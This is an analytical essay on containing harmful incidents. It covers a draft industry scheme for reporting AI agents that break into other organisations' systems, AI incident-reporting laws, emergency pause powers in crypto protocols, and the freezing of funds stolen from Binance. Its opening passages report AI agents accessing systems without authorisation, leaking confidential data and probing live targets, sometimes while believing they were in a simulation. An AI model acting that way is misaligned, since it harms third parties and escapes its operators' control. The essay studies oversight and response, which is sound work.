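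According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report an incident if an AI system

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. The draft says "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an agent's attack on a real company would be reportable even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. Members would preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls and record of actions, along with the identities, permissions and credentials it used.

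The draft requires members to notify affected organisations as soon as possible. They must also send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary report within 30 days where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

Only the early notices can do much to contain an incident. Hugging Face found its July intrusion by Thursday, July 16, so a report to SAFE could have arrived as late as July 22, two days after Hugging Face and OpenAI had matched their stolen credentials. The duty to notify affected organisations is much more useful, but a member can only notify organisations it knows about. The draft would be stronger if the exchange also compared credential hashes and server names every hour, which could connect two members unaware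 of each other's incidents.

In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed the SAFE draft as a request for comments, and Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* described SAFE as expected from the group. Moving to the Linux Foundation took control of the alliance away from Nvidia, which should make it easier for Nvidia's competitors to join. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members when the draft came out, although their models had caused the incidents that prompted it. Both companies back Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates repairs to open-source software, so they are evidently willing to work with the foundation on security.

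SAFE's draft has no safe harbour for companies that report. Its drafters compare it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others confidentially report safety problems to NASA. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* lists what makes that system work: NASA, not the aviation regulator, receives the reports, it removes names before the reports enter the database, and the law waives penalties for reports that qualify. The draft leaves regulators and injured parties with all their legal rights, so the records a company preserves could become evidence against it in court.

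Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But Nvidia helped write the draft, and most of the organisations he was describing had chosen to join. Companies may be less willing to file a report when their own agent has just broken into a stranger's servers and they could stay quiet.

### What the law requires

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group of AI developers, distinguishes information sharing, which can be informal and continuous, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that formal reports go to a designated government body. That body may have no direct way to stop an agent, and may have no reason to contact the furniture maker's second supplier.

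Article 55, one of two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cyber-security breaches, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, so in the July case they would have started only after OpenAI and Hugging Face had made the match.

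Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Reports of serious incidents go to national market surveillance authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* gives a general limit of 15 days, shortened to ten days for a death and two days for the most severe categories. It also notes that a first report may be incomplete. The European Commission scheduled this duty for August 2026, but later proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules it depends on.

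California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

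| Report | Who receives it | First deadline | Can it help with containment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL 911 | Volunteer responders, then operators they contact | None; victims call when they choose | Yes, if the call comes early |
| SAFE notice (draft) | Affected organisations | As soon as possible | Yes, if the sender knows who they are |
| SAFE confidential report (draft) | The exchange | Four business days | Only in a long-running incident |
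| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days | Rarely; it may help against later attacks |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days | Rarely |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; another authority if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only the 24-hour report, and only in a slow emergency |
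| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | New York State | 72 hours | Occasionally |

Under the AI Act, organisations using a high-risk system must tell its provider immediately when they have reason to think it poses a risk, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting*. The provider may then be able to correct the system for every customer. No similar rule requires the provider to warn an unrelated party whose servers its model has entered.

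Many agent incidents would not be reportable. The AI Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A theft of timber and fittings would very likely meet neither definition. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident to European regulators, but Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that similar incidents may not qualify in future.

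These laws have other uses. A regulator that receives 20 reports can see a pattern that no single company could, and a deadline gives a company's security staff an argument against colleagues who want to wait. But a government that wants to help with containment needs something closer to a hotline. The United States is trying this for fraud. *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (Markovic, 2026) describes a new centre that links police with private companies so that they can pause scam victims' payments.

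### Liability and tip-offs

The main objection to early sharing is the risk to the company that shares. Its first account may be wrong, a plaintiff may quote it, and a customer may treat a warning as a confession. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident under the Act is not an admission of wrongdoing. That reassurance helps with regulators but does not stop a victim from suing over the incident.

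The strength of the objection depends on what the company sends. A full transcript of an agent's reasoning, sent to an exchange with many members, could give a plaintiff most of the evidence for a lawsuit. Asking a supplier to cancel a login that may be stolen reveals little that the supplier would not soon find out. Keeping quiet also creates liability, because the losses continue and the victims will later ask when the company knew.

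Lawmakers could also protect companies from lawsuits over sending the short message, but not over the conduct behind it. Under certain conditions, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack, although Congress let it lapse for several weeks in 2025. SAFE's drafters can't create such a shield themselves, but they could ask for one. They could also separate the urgent notice from the detailed report, so that the notice can go out before a company's lawyers have reviewed the report.

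Tipping off attackers is a more serious risk before containment than after. An intruder who learns of the investigation may delete logs, use the remaining credentials at once, or move the money faster. Even a public label on a thief's address warns the thief as well as the exchanges. SEAL's small war rooms and its ban on talking to the press are a reasonable response, and operators can also agree to cancel all of an agent's credentials at the same minute. But delaying warnings until secrecy is assured makes little sense when the attacker already knows that something is wrong. In the furniture maker's case, the outsider could tell as soon as the bank blocked the first payment, while the suppliers still didn't know.

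## Choosing how much to stop and how fast

Operators who have found each other still have to agree on what to switch off and who gives the order. The furniture maker's bank could block a single payee, every payment to a new recipient, or the whole account. A night-shift clerk could do any of these in a minute, while a committee of managers might need an hour. But letting the clerk decide gives the clerk a power that someone could misuse or steal.

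In their paper on emergency powers, Elem and Talmon treat this choice as a calculation. They sort the powers by how much they stop and who can use them, propose a formula for the cost of each design, and compare it with a decade of cryptocurrency thefts. Both the sorting and the formula are useful, but the evidence supports only some of the paper's conclusions.

### Scope and authority

Scope is how much an intervention stops. Elem and Talmon distinguish five levels, from the widest to the narrowest.

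| Scope | What stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Everything on one blockchain | Berachain's validators halted the chain in November 2025 |
| Asset | A particular token, whoever holds it | A governance board stopped several major tokens from leaving Gnosis Chain over its bridges in November 2025 |
| Protocol | One whole service | The stablecoin protocol Beanstalk shut down in April 2022 after a $182 million theft |
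| Module | One function of a service | The lending protocol Rari paused borrowing of one stablecoin in April 2022 |
| Account | Particular addresses | The Flow blockchain restricted 1,060 addresses in December 2025, under 0.01% of its accounts |

Authority to trigger the intervention can rest with a signer set, a delegated body or a governance process. A signer set is a fixed group of keyholders, sometimes just one. In March 2024, the lending protocol Liqwid gave its core team a switch that needs a single signature and can stop market activity within 5 to 15 minutes. A delegated body is a committee with a limited mandate. The trading protocol Curve has one that can stop the issue of reward tokens but cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals. A governance process is a formal vote or another way for the wider community to decide. In March 2023, when the stablecoin USDC lost its peg to the dollar,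 the token holders of MakerDAO, which issues a rival stablecoin, voted to pause a facility for swapping the two.

Some cases are hard to classify. Elem and Talmon attribute the BNB Chain halt to a signer set and a freeze on the Sui blockchain to a delegated body, although in both cases the validators agreed among themselves to stop processing transactions. Such ambiguity matters more here than it would in a large dataset, because their detailed one has only 52 cases.

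A vote may also be less broad than it sounds. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which token holders vote on how to run a protocol and spend its money. Holders can let a delegate vote for them, and in the median DAO the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated votes. In about two-thirds of the DAOs where the researchers could check, that delegate alone could meet the minimum turnout. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee winning, and the study found no evidence that these delegates abuse their position. Still, such a vote is as slow as any mass decision, even though a few delegates may hold much of the power, as signers do in a signer set.

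A grid based on scope and authority also leaves out details that users would want to know. Madhwal and colleagues add whether a power activates automatically, how long its effects last, and who reviews its use afterwards. A pause that expires after a day grants much less power than one that lasts until the signers lift it, but both would be in the same box of the grid.

### What an emergency power costs

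Elem and Talmon compare designs by their expected cost:

> expected cost = standing cost + the sum, over all event types, of probability × (containment time × damage rate + disruption cost)

An event type is a kind of attack or failure, such as a stolen key or a flaw in a contract, and its probability is the chance that it happens in a given period, such as a year. The damage rate is the money lost per minute while the event continues. Containment time is how long the people with authority take to stop it. The disruption cost is the harm to everyone else using the service, and it depends mainly on scope. The formula also covers false alarms, which are events with a damage rate of zero.

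Giving someone the power to stop a system reduces users' trust in it or its value, even if nobody ever uses that power. Some users will keep less money in a protocol if its managers can freeze it.

The formula treats disruption as a fixed amount, however long the interruption lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that a three-hour pause isn't three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. They add that multiplying disruption by containment time would make a three-day vote look 144 times as disruptive as signers who take 30 minutes. That would be wrong, because containment time runs before the pause begins. But the length of the pause does matter to anyone with a deadline.

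Their suggested estimate of disruption is also very low. It multiplies one minute of trading in the affected part of the service by a factor for how much the community dislikes interventions. For a service with $144 million of trading a day, this gives $100,000 before the multiplier.

### A worked example

A hypothetical pool holds $100 million and loses $1 million a minute during an attack. Three signers could pause it after 30 minutes, a council after 75 minutes, and a vote after a week, by which time the pool would be empty. Pausing causes $5 million of disruption. The standing cost is $4 million a year for the signers, $1 million for the council and $0.1 million for the vote.

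With the signers in charge, an attack costs $30 million in losses plus $5 million in disruption. If the chance of an attack is 5% a year, the expected annual cost is 5% of $35 million, or $1.75 million. The standing cost brings the total to $5.75 million.

| Who can pause | Cost of an attack | Standing cost | Total at 1% | Total at 5% | Total at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | $35M | $4M | $4.35M | $5.75M | **$7.5M** |
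| Council | $80M | $1M | $1.8M | **$5.0M** | $9.0M |
| Vote | $105M | $0.1M | **$1.15M** | $5.35M | $10.6M |

The vote is cheapest when the chance of an attack is 1%, the council at 5%, and the signers at 10%. The council is cheapest between about 3.6% and 6.7%. Few designers know their protocol's chance of an attack to within three percentage points, so they should compare the costs across a range of probabilities before relying on any one result.

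The example caps losses at the size of the pool, but the published formula does not. Without the cap, losses over the 10,080 minutes of a week-long vote would reach about $10 billion, though the pool holds only $100 million, and the vote's total at 1% would be about $101 million.

With the cap, the vote stops nothing, since there is nothing left to stop. A pool with no emergency power would lose $100 million in an attack but have no disruption and no standing cost. Its total would be $1.0 million at 1%, $5.0 million at 5% and $10 million at 10%. That is always cheaper than the vote and ties with the council at 5%. A community might still want a vote because it can help recover the money later, but the formula doesn't count recovery.

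The example also assumes that the signers act. In slides for a talk on the paper, Elem and Talmon observe that a keyholder who intervenes leaves a signature on the record, while one who does nothing can later say the situation was unclear. If the signers failed to act in three attacks out of ten, their total at 10% would rise from $7.5 million to $9.45 million. The council would then be cheaper, provided its own members always acted.

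Finally, not every theft proceeds at a steady rate. In a flash loan attack, the thief borrows a large sum, uses it to exploit a flaw and repays it, all in one transaction. Elem and Talmon conclude that protocols vulnerable to these attacks need the fastest responders, but a pause half an hour later can protect only what the first transaction left behind, which may be nothing.

The alternative is to check transactions before they run. In January 2026, Linea, a network built on Ethereum, adopted a system from the company Phylax that simulates each transaction and drops it if it would break a rule that a protocol has registered. One such rule is that a healthy loan must not become eligible for forced sale within a single transaction. Elem and Talmon credit the system with zero false positives, but that holds only if the rule is right, because a badly written rule would block legitimate users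 too.

### Putting a number on standing cost

The choice between signers and council in the example depends heavily on the standing costs, which are invented. If the signers' standing cost were $3 million instead of $4 million, they would beat the council at 5%.

Nobody seems to have a good way to measure the real standing cost. Elem and Talmon propose multiplying a protocol's market value by a discount rate for the type of power, then adjusting for how the community feels about that power. For a protocol worth $400 million, a 1% discount and neutral feelings give the $4 million in the example. But the right discount rate seems unsettled. The dataset's creator asked readers what rate different mechanisms should carry in *Legitimate Overrides*, the forum post that announced the dataset. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research programme for the Cardano blockchain, plans to use the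 framework and lists the standing cost among its open questions.

To measure community sentiment, Elem and Talmon collected 271 posts from governance forums and Twitter and scored them with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 to +1 by its positive and negative words. They report an average of +0.028 and infer that communities tend to accept emergency interventions, though with a lot of variation. Posts about a recovery by StakeWise, a service for staking ether, averaged +0.210, while posts about an intervention at the lending protocol Aave averaged −0.201.

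This is weak evidence of legitimacy. VADER would count "great" as positive both in a post thanking the team for its great work and in one that says "great, another backdoor". People who stayed away from the protocol because of its emergency powers are unlikely to be on its forum. Of the 271 posts, 148 came from general Twitter discussions, not from the seven incidents under study. The average is also misleading because it is taken over ten equally weighted groups of posts, so the three posts about Gnosis count for as much as 50 from Twitter. Giving every post equal weight lowers the average to about +0.007. Either figure is too close to zero to support a conclusion about what communities accept.

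Even if the scores were accurate, they would raise or lower the standing cost across the seven incidents by only about a fifth, whereas the choice between a discount of 0.1% and one of 1% changes it tenfold.

Market prices might be a better guide to the standing cost, but nobody can yet identify it in them. Madhwal and colleagues tested whether the way a DAO distributes its votes helps explain the monthly returns on its token. Across 27 DAOs, bitcoin's price movements explained 25.9% of the variation in returns, and adding the concentration of votes and the number of delegates raised this to 26.2%. The standing cost could still be large, because the test concerned ordinary voting rather than emergency powers, and monthly returns would not show a discount that investors applied years ago.

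The behaviour of protocols is somewhat more persuasive. After StakeWise used an emergency power to recover $20.7 million, its team started a vote to give the power up. The team had just seen how much the power could save and apparently still thought it wasn't worth keeping. VeChain, a blockchain, publicly objected when the exchange Bybit listed it among networks with hidden freezing powers, saying its blocklist came from a community vote in 2019, not from a key held by one company. VeChain evidently expected users to care who controls a freeze as well as whether one is possible.

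Bybit's report also suggests that users may not know about some of these powers. It covered 166 blockchains and found that 16 had active freezing functions and another 19 had the elements needed to create one. A power that nobody has noticed does little harm until somebody uses it, and then all the harm may come at once.

### What 705 incidents show

Elem and Talmon's 705 incidents involved losses of $78.81 billion, but no emergency power could have prevented most of those losses. Ten collapses, including those of the exchange FTX and the stablecoin project Terra, account for $61.80 billion. Another 94 incidents were frauds, phishing and other losses that a pause could not have stopped. The remaining 601 incidents, which were eligible for intervention, account for $9.60 billion.

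The 130 incidents in which somebody intervened were mostly large and accounted for more than three-quarters of the eligible money. According to Elem's project site, Legitimate Intervention Framework, the interventions prevented $2.51 billion of losses. Some of the other 471 incidents involved protocols that had no emergency power to use, so those were not failures to act.

The 52 interventions with verified timing divide as follows.

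| Authority | Cases | Median containment time | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Governance process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The last column averages the scores of individual cases, which range from 0% to 100%, so 38.0% does not mean that signers succeeded in 38% of cases. The project's charts, also on Legitimate Intervention Framework, show that most interventions saved either more than 80% of the money or less than 20%. The signers' average therefore probably combines some near-complete successes with a larger number of near-complete failures.

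The 87.8% containment rate for community votes mainly reflects how much money communities eventually got back, often because somebody faster had stopped it from moving. It is the highest rate in the table even though votes are the slowest response, too slow to contain a theft that takes minutes. On Sui, validators had already frozen $162 million before stakeholders voted on what to do with it. On Gnosis Chain, a freeze also came first, and the vote authorised a change to the network's software that recovered the money. The 2016 Ethereum vote reversed a theft after the fact, and MakerDAO's vote dealt with a falling stablecoin rather than a thief. The fifth case is VeChain's blocklist. Elem and Talmon themselves call the five cases "mixed recovery/hybrid" in their slides.

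The averages also depend on very few cases. The paper's main text gives governance processes a success rate of 73.2% on six cases, and an appendix with revised classifications keeps five of them. Those five score 100, 100, 100, 73 and 66, which average 87.8%. Adding a sixth case with a score of zero brings the average back to 73.2%, so it seems that moving a single case raised the result by almost 15 points. The delegated bodies would also have lost their lead over the signers if two of their nine cases had failed completely instead of succeeding completely, since their average would have been about 32%, below the signers' 38.0%.

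Case selection is probably an even larger problem. Legitimate Intervention Framework reports a 67.6% success rate for signer sets across all 130 interventions, against roughly 38% in the smaller set of cases. The choice of cases can therefore change the result by about 30 points, nearly twice the gap between signers and councils. The project presents the higher rate as good news for signers, but it also warns on its site that teams are more likely to publicise interventions that worked.

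### Is there a golden hour?

The front page of the Legitimate Intervention Framework's site, *Legitimate Overrides*, describes a "golden hour" for intervention. Its chart shows interventions within 60 minutes saving 82.5% of the money on average, and those after 24 hours saving only 10.9%. Faster intervention surely helps, other things being equal, but these two numbers are doubtful because the same pair appears elsewhere with different meanings. Another chart on the site uses them for the success of recent and early interventions, and the forum post gives them as the success rates for 2025 and 2024. It is very unlikely that all of these uses are correct.

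The golden hour also fits badly with the table. The median for signers is about 30 minutes, so they contained at least half their cases within the hour. If those cases had an average score of 82.5%, the signers' overall average would be at least 41% even if every other case scored zero, but the table gives 38.0%.

Another problem is that Elem and Talmon measure speed from the first credible alert, which leaves out the time before the attack is detected. Thieves took about $625 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022, and nobody noticed for six days. A team that froze the thieves' addresses half an hour after the alert would look fast in the data, even though the thieves had already had nearly a week. The formula counts damage from the start of the attack, so a designer who puts the 30-minute median into it will underestimate the losses unless the attack is detected immediately.

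*SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, a 2022 survey, measured response time from the start of the incident and found much slower responses. Of the victims it studied, 87 could pause their contracts, and 51 did so within 48 hours, but only one did so within the first hour. The survey covers incidents only through April 2022, and monitoring has improved since then. Even so, the contrast suggests that a protocol may gain more from detecting attacks sooner than from getting its signers to act faster.

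### Whether narrow interventions work as well

Elem and Talmon report that interventions on accounts and modules were at least as successful as those on whole protocols or networks, and slightly faster at the median. This would be a strong argument for narrow interventions, because responders could spare bystanders without allowing greater losses.

But the comparison is between dissimilar attacks. The project's charts show a median loss above $100 million for network-wide interventions and about $5 million for interventions on modules. Responders may halt a whole blockchain because the attack is too large or too confusing for a narrower response. They can freeze accounts only if they know which ones to freeze, and attacks where they know this are already among the easier ones.

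The data do not show how much less disruptive narrow interventions are, either, because Elem and Talmon used the breadth of an intervention as a stand-in for its disruption. This assumes that narrow interventions disrupt less, which is plausible. The success rates for individual combinations are also inconsistent. For account freezes by delegated bodies, the rate is 78% in the charts and 92% on the front page.

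### A few very large losses

The pattern of losses is better established. Fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the eligible losses. The median eligible incident cost $2.4 million, but a few very large thefts raise the average to about $16 million. Because losses are this heavy-tailed, most of the value of an emergency power comes from its use in one or two very large incidents. A protocol should design the power for those incidents, even if the signers spend most of their time on small ones.

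Elem and Talmon make the stronger claim that losses follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which large events become rarer at a fixed proportional rate. They fit an exponent of 1.33 and treat a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation, but in the usual test for power laws, a p-value that low would be a reason to reject one. The p-value in that test is the chance of data fitting at least this badly if the power law were true, and *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) rules a power law out when it is 0.1 or less. Many things are heavy-tailed without following a power law, as *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) shows for the unspent amounts recorded on the bitcoin blockchain.

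This matters because the cost formula relies on averages, and some power laws have no finite average. In their slides, Elem and Talmon take the exponent of 1.33 to mean that losses have a finite average but infinite variance. This is right if the exponent describes how quickly the chance of exceeding a given loss falls as the loss grows. If it instead describes the relative frequency of each size of loss, any exponent below 2 implies an infinite average, and the expected cost would have no meaningful value. A thief can't take more than a protocol holds, so capping losses at that amount, as in the worked example, keeps the average finite under either reading.

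### Fast powers for stopping, slow ones for everything after

None of these objections affects the difference in speed between a vote and a small group, because that difference doesn't depend on the sample. A vote needs a proposal, time for people to take part, and often a further delay before the result takes effect. Madhwal and colleagues describe how an upgrade approved by voters at the lending protocol Compound began handing out tokens by mistake in September 2021, and the repair had to go through the same voting process.

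Aave did better in November 2023. After learning of a flaw, it used its emergency powers to pause the affected markets, then left recovery and reopening to its ordinary governance. This division of work also explains the strange success rates. Small groups are good at stopping things, and once there is no thief to pursue, the community can take weeks to decide who should get the money.

The case for councils is weaker. Elem and Talmon call them the "sweet spot" between signers and votes, but nine cases are too few to establish that, and in the worked example the council has the lowest total cost only within a narrow range of attack probabilities. Limiting responders' powers may matter more than choosing who they are. Suppose the invented pool's signers could impose only a 24-hour pause, which lapsed unless the council renewed it, and that this limit halved their standing cost to $2 million.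 At a 5% chance of attack, their total would fall to $3.75 million, below the council's $5.0 million.

*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) gives similar advice for rollups, networks that process transactions separately and record the results on a larger blockchain. It describes security councils as useful circuit breakers but recommends strict limits on their emergency powers. It also recommends at least 30 days' notice before non-emergency changes to the most sensitive functions, so that users who object can leave.

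Limits can also be too tight. The trading protocol Balancer could no longer pause some of its pools when attackers found a flaw in them, because that power had expired. Elem and Talmon therefore recommend ending such a power only when the protocol reaches security milestones, such as a long period in which paid bug hunters find nothing critical. They also recommend that communities periodically renew a council's mandate and publish in advance the criteria for intervening, including the type of attack and the share of funds at risk. Signers then have less reason to do nothing, because they can point to a published threshold.

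The furniture maker's bank could apply the same idea without a formula. It could let its night clerk block payments to new recipients until morning, but require a manager's approval to close the account. If the clerk blocks a payment by mistake, a new supplier gets its money a few hours late.

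## Freezing stolen assets through issuers and exchanges

Tether and Circle can freeze one stablecoin holder's account without stopping anyone else's. Their main coins, USDT and USDC, make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation, according to *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026). The two companies therefore often decide whether stolen dollars on a blockchain can still move.

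### How a blocklist works

A token's smart contract keeps a table of addresses and their balances, and a transfer lowers one balance and raises another. An issuer that wants to be able to freeze funds adds a second table, the blocklist. Before changing any balance, the contract checks the blocklist for the sender's address and rejects the transfer if the address is listed, even if the signature is valid. Adding or removing an address requires the issuer's keys.

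The Sonic freeze failed because the thief authorised a different address to move the money. The USDT and USDC contracts prevent this by checking whether the address that owns the tokens is blocked, whoever submits the transfer. But they block whole addresses, so an issuer can't freeze $200 of stolen USDC in a wallet without also freezing the owner's other $50,000 of USDC. Each blockchain also has its own copy of the contract with its own blocklist, so if a thief spreads tokens over four networks, the issuer has to block the thief on all four.

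Issuers also differ in what they can do after a freeze. Tether can destroy blocked tokens and issue new ones to the victim, and has returned about $1.2 billion from past incidents, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). Circle's contract has no function for destroying and reissuing blocked tokens.

Bitcoin and ether have no contract of this kind. The network creates the coins as payment to the computers that process transactions, and those computers all keep the record of balances, so nobody holds a key that could add a thief to a blocklist.

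An exchange can freeze any coin, including bitcoin, but only after somebody deposits it there. A customer's balance is an entry in the exchange's database, so the exchange can hold back just the suspicious amount. It also usually knows who the customer is. An exchange can also stop handling an asset entirely. When somebody took about 4,000 bitcoin from the Liquid Network in September 2026, its developers asked exchanges to pause deposits and withdrawals of the network's own version of bitcoin.

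### The theft from Binance

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, more than four times the previous record. Binance's security report, which Chowdhary (2026) summarises in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, traces the theft to an employee's compromised computer. On October 20 the thieves used that computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take over two engineers' access to the company's wallet systems. Nine days later they reached the software that signs Binance's transactions. Binance's investigation did not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft on its own. The FBI blamed North Korea, whose mission to the United Nations denied it.

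The thieves emptied "hot" wallets, whose keys an exchange keeps online so it can pay customers automatically. The times below come from Chowdhary and TRM Labs' count, as given in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | The main transfers begin; most of the money leaves within about 20 minutes |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a researcher at SEAL, contacts Tether |
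| 21:01 | Tether blocks 971.1 million USDT in the thieves' main wallet |
| 21:04 | Circle blocks 823 million USDC |
| 21:15 | Binance publicly acknowledges a "potential security issue" |
| 21:18 | Circle announces that it has frozen more than $800 million |
| About 21:25 | Tether announces that it has frozen more than $1.5 billion |
| 22:01 | Ripple blocks 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
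| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial blocks 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 |

Tether acted 23 minutes after Monahan's message but 56 minutes after the transfers began. The thieves had more than half an hour before anyone is known to have contacted an issuer.

Monahan did not work for Binance. Weeks and Kharif report that Binance and the US government both asked the issuers to act, and Circle said it coordinated its freeze with law enforcement. These accounts are compatible if Monahan raised the alarm and the formal requests followed, though it is unclear whether Binance's request reached Tether before or after the first freeze. Either way, Tether blocked almost a billion dollars 14 minutes before the victim publicly acknowledged a problem.

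The thieves accepted large losses to get out of coins that an issuer could freeze. They sold about 325 million USDT for ether then worth about $285 million, a loss that *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) puts at more than 12%. They also deposited 60 million USDT with Aave and borrowed about 19,760 ether against it, worth roughly $46 million, which was in effect another sale if they never intended to repay.

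Binance halted withdrawals, and Novaknown reports that ordinary customers trading with borrowed money could not deposit more collateral, so they lost their positions.

### Why the totals differ

Estimates of the amount stolen vary less than the totals reported frozen. Binance puts the theft at $6.34 billion, TRM Labs at $6.36 billion and Elliptic, another tracing firm, at $6.43 billion. These estimates differ by less than 2% because the coins were priced in different ways.

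| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 23:35 UTC | Binance | $2.54 billion |
| October 30, 00:30 UTC | TRM Labs | About $2.7 billion |
| October 30, 19:33 UTC | Binance | About $3 billion |
| November 3 | Binance | About $2.85 billion |
| November 12 | US authorities | More than $2.7 billion |
| November 20 | Elliptic | $2.85 billion |

By TRM's count, issuers and other operators had frozen $2.69 billion. Tether had frozen about $1.77 billion of this, Circle about $825 million, and Ripple, World Liberty and the Arbitrum network's security council together roughly $100 million.

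The $3 billion is harder to explain. EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) describes it as a combined total from law enforcement, issuers, tracing firms and others. Such totals can easily include the same money twice, which might be why Binance's figure fell to $2.85 billion four days later. Another possible reason is disagreement over how much Circle froze. Weeks and Kharif put the amount at $1.1 billion, which would bring TRM's sum to $2.97 billion. Most other accounts, including Circle's first announcement, fit $823 million better.

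*US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports the US authorities' figure, which almost certainly includes some of the assets that issuers froze. Adding the two figures would give $5.5 billion, far more than anyone else has found.

TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) estimates that the thieves still held about $2.4 billion. Novaknown identifies this as more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. That leaves about $1.26 billion in neither group. It includes $296 million of XRP, which Ripple could not block, although it had blocked its own dollar token. It also includes 300 million USDT that the thieves put into JustLend, a lending protocol. A lending pool mixes depositors' tokens at shared addresses, so blocking one would also freeze other people's money.

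### Where the money is now

Most of the frozen money has not been released. By November 20, Binance had not said how much it had recovered, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). An independent investigator put the recovered amount at about $32 million, or 0.5% of the theft, but that money was still subject to a vote by Arbitrum's token holders. Customers no longer depend on the recovery, because Binance had replaced all the missing assets by November 13 using its own money and its insurance funds.

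The thieves had not moved the original bitcoin or most of the ether by November 7, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Between November 17 and 20 they emptied five of their nine largest ether wallets, which held about 488,000 ether. They sent most of it to new addresses and exchanged about 39,000 ether for bitcoin through THORChain, a protocol that swaps coins between blockchains. They had also passed at least 2,310 bitcoin through coinjoins, which merge many people's transactions so that observers can't easily match senders with recipients.

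On November 20, Elliptic estimated that the thieves still held $2.35 billion, including the 18,270 bitcoin taken directly from Binance, which hadn't moved. The total is close to TRM's figure from the night of the theft, but bitcoin and ether had both lost value since then, so the similar totals don't mean the thieves held the same coins. Elliptic saw few signs that they had turned any of them into cash.

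On November 18, a court in Abu Dhabi granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion, covering a list of about 26,000 addresses that Binance can update. Binance sent notices to wallets through bitcoin transactions, in English, Korean and Chinese. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the wallets Binance targeted held about 21,543 bitcoin. The order can't stop those coins from moving, and North Korean hackers are unlikely to obey it. It is more useful at exchanges, because it gives them a legal reason to freeze the coins if they arrive there.

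### Why the freeze at Bitget caught so little

Five weeks before the Binance theft, thieves took $387.5 million from Bitget, a smaller exchange. Tether and Circle froze $318,000 of it, less than 0.1%. White reports in *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals* that the thieves had swapped the vast majority into coins that no issuer controls.

The size of the Binance theft probably helped the issuers. The thieves sold about 325 million USDT at a 12% loss before Tether could block it, almost as much as the whole Bitget theft. Selling another billion that quickly would have cost them far more, because a thief with billions runs out of buyers. A thief with a few hundred million dollars can sell nearly all of it before the first freeze.

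The mix of assets matters at least as much. In February 2025, thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, almost all of it in ether, and weeks later responders had frozen only about 3%. Novaknown is only partly right to conclude that the difference at Binance came from the thieves taking more coins that had an issuer, and not from the quality of the response, because issuers don't always act. In April 2026, somebody stole about $280 million from the trading protocol Drift and moved more than 232 million USDC from one blockchain to another. *Tether Moves To Freeze $344 Million In Crypto Amid US Probe* (2026) quotes an online investigator who said the thief used Circle's own transfer service and needed over 100 transactions and six hours. Circle could have blocked this money but didn't.

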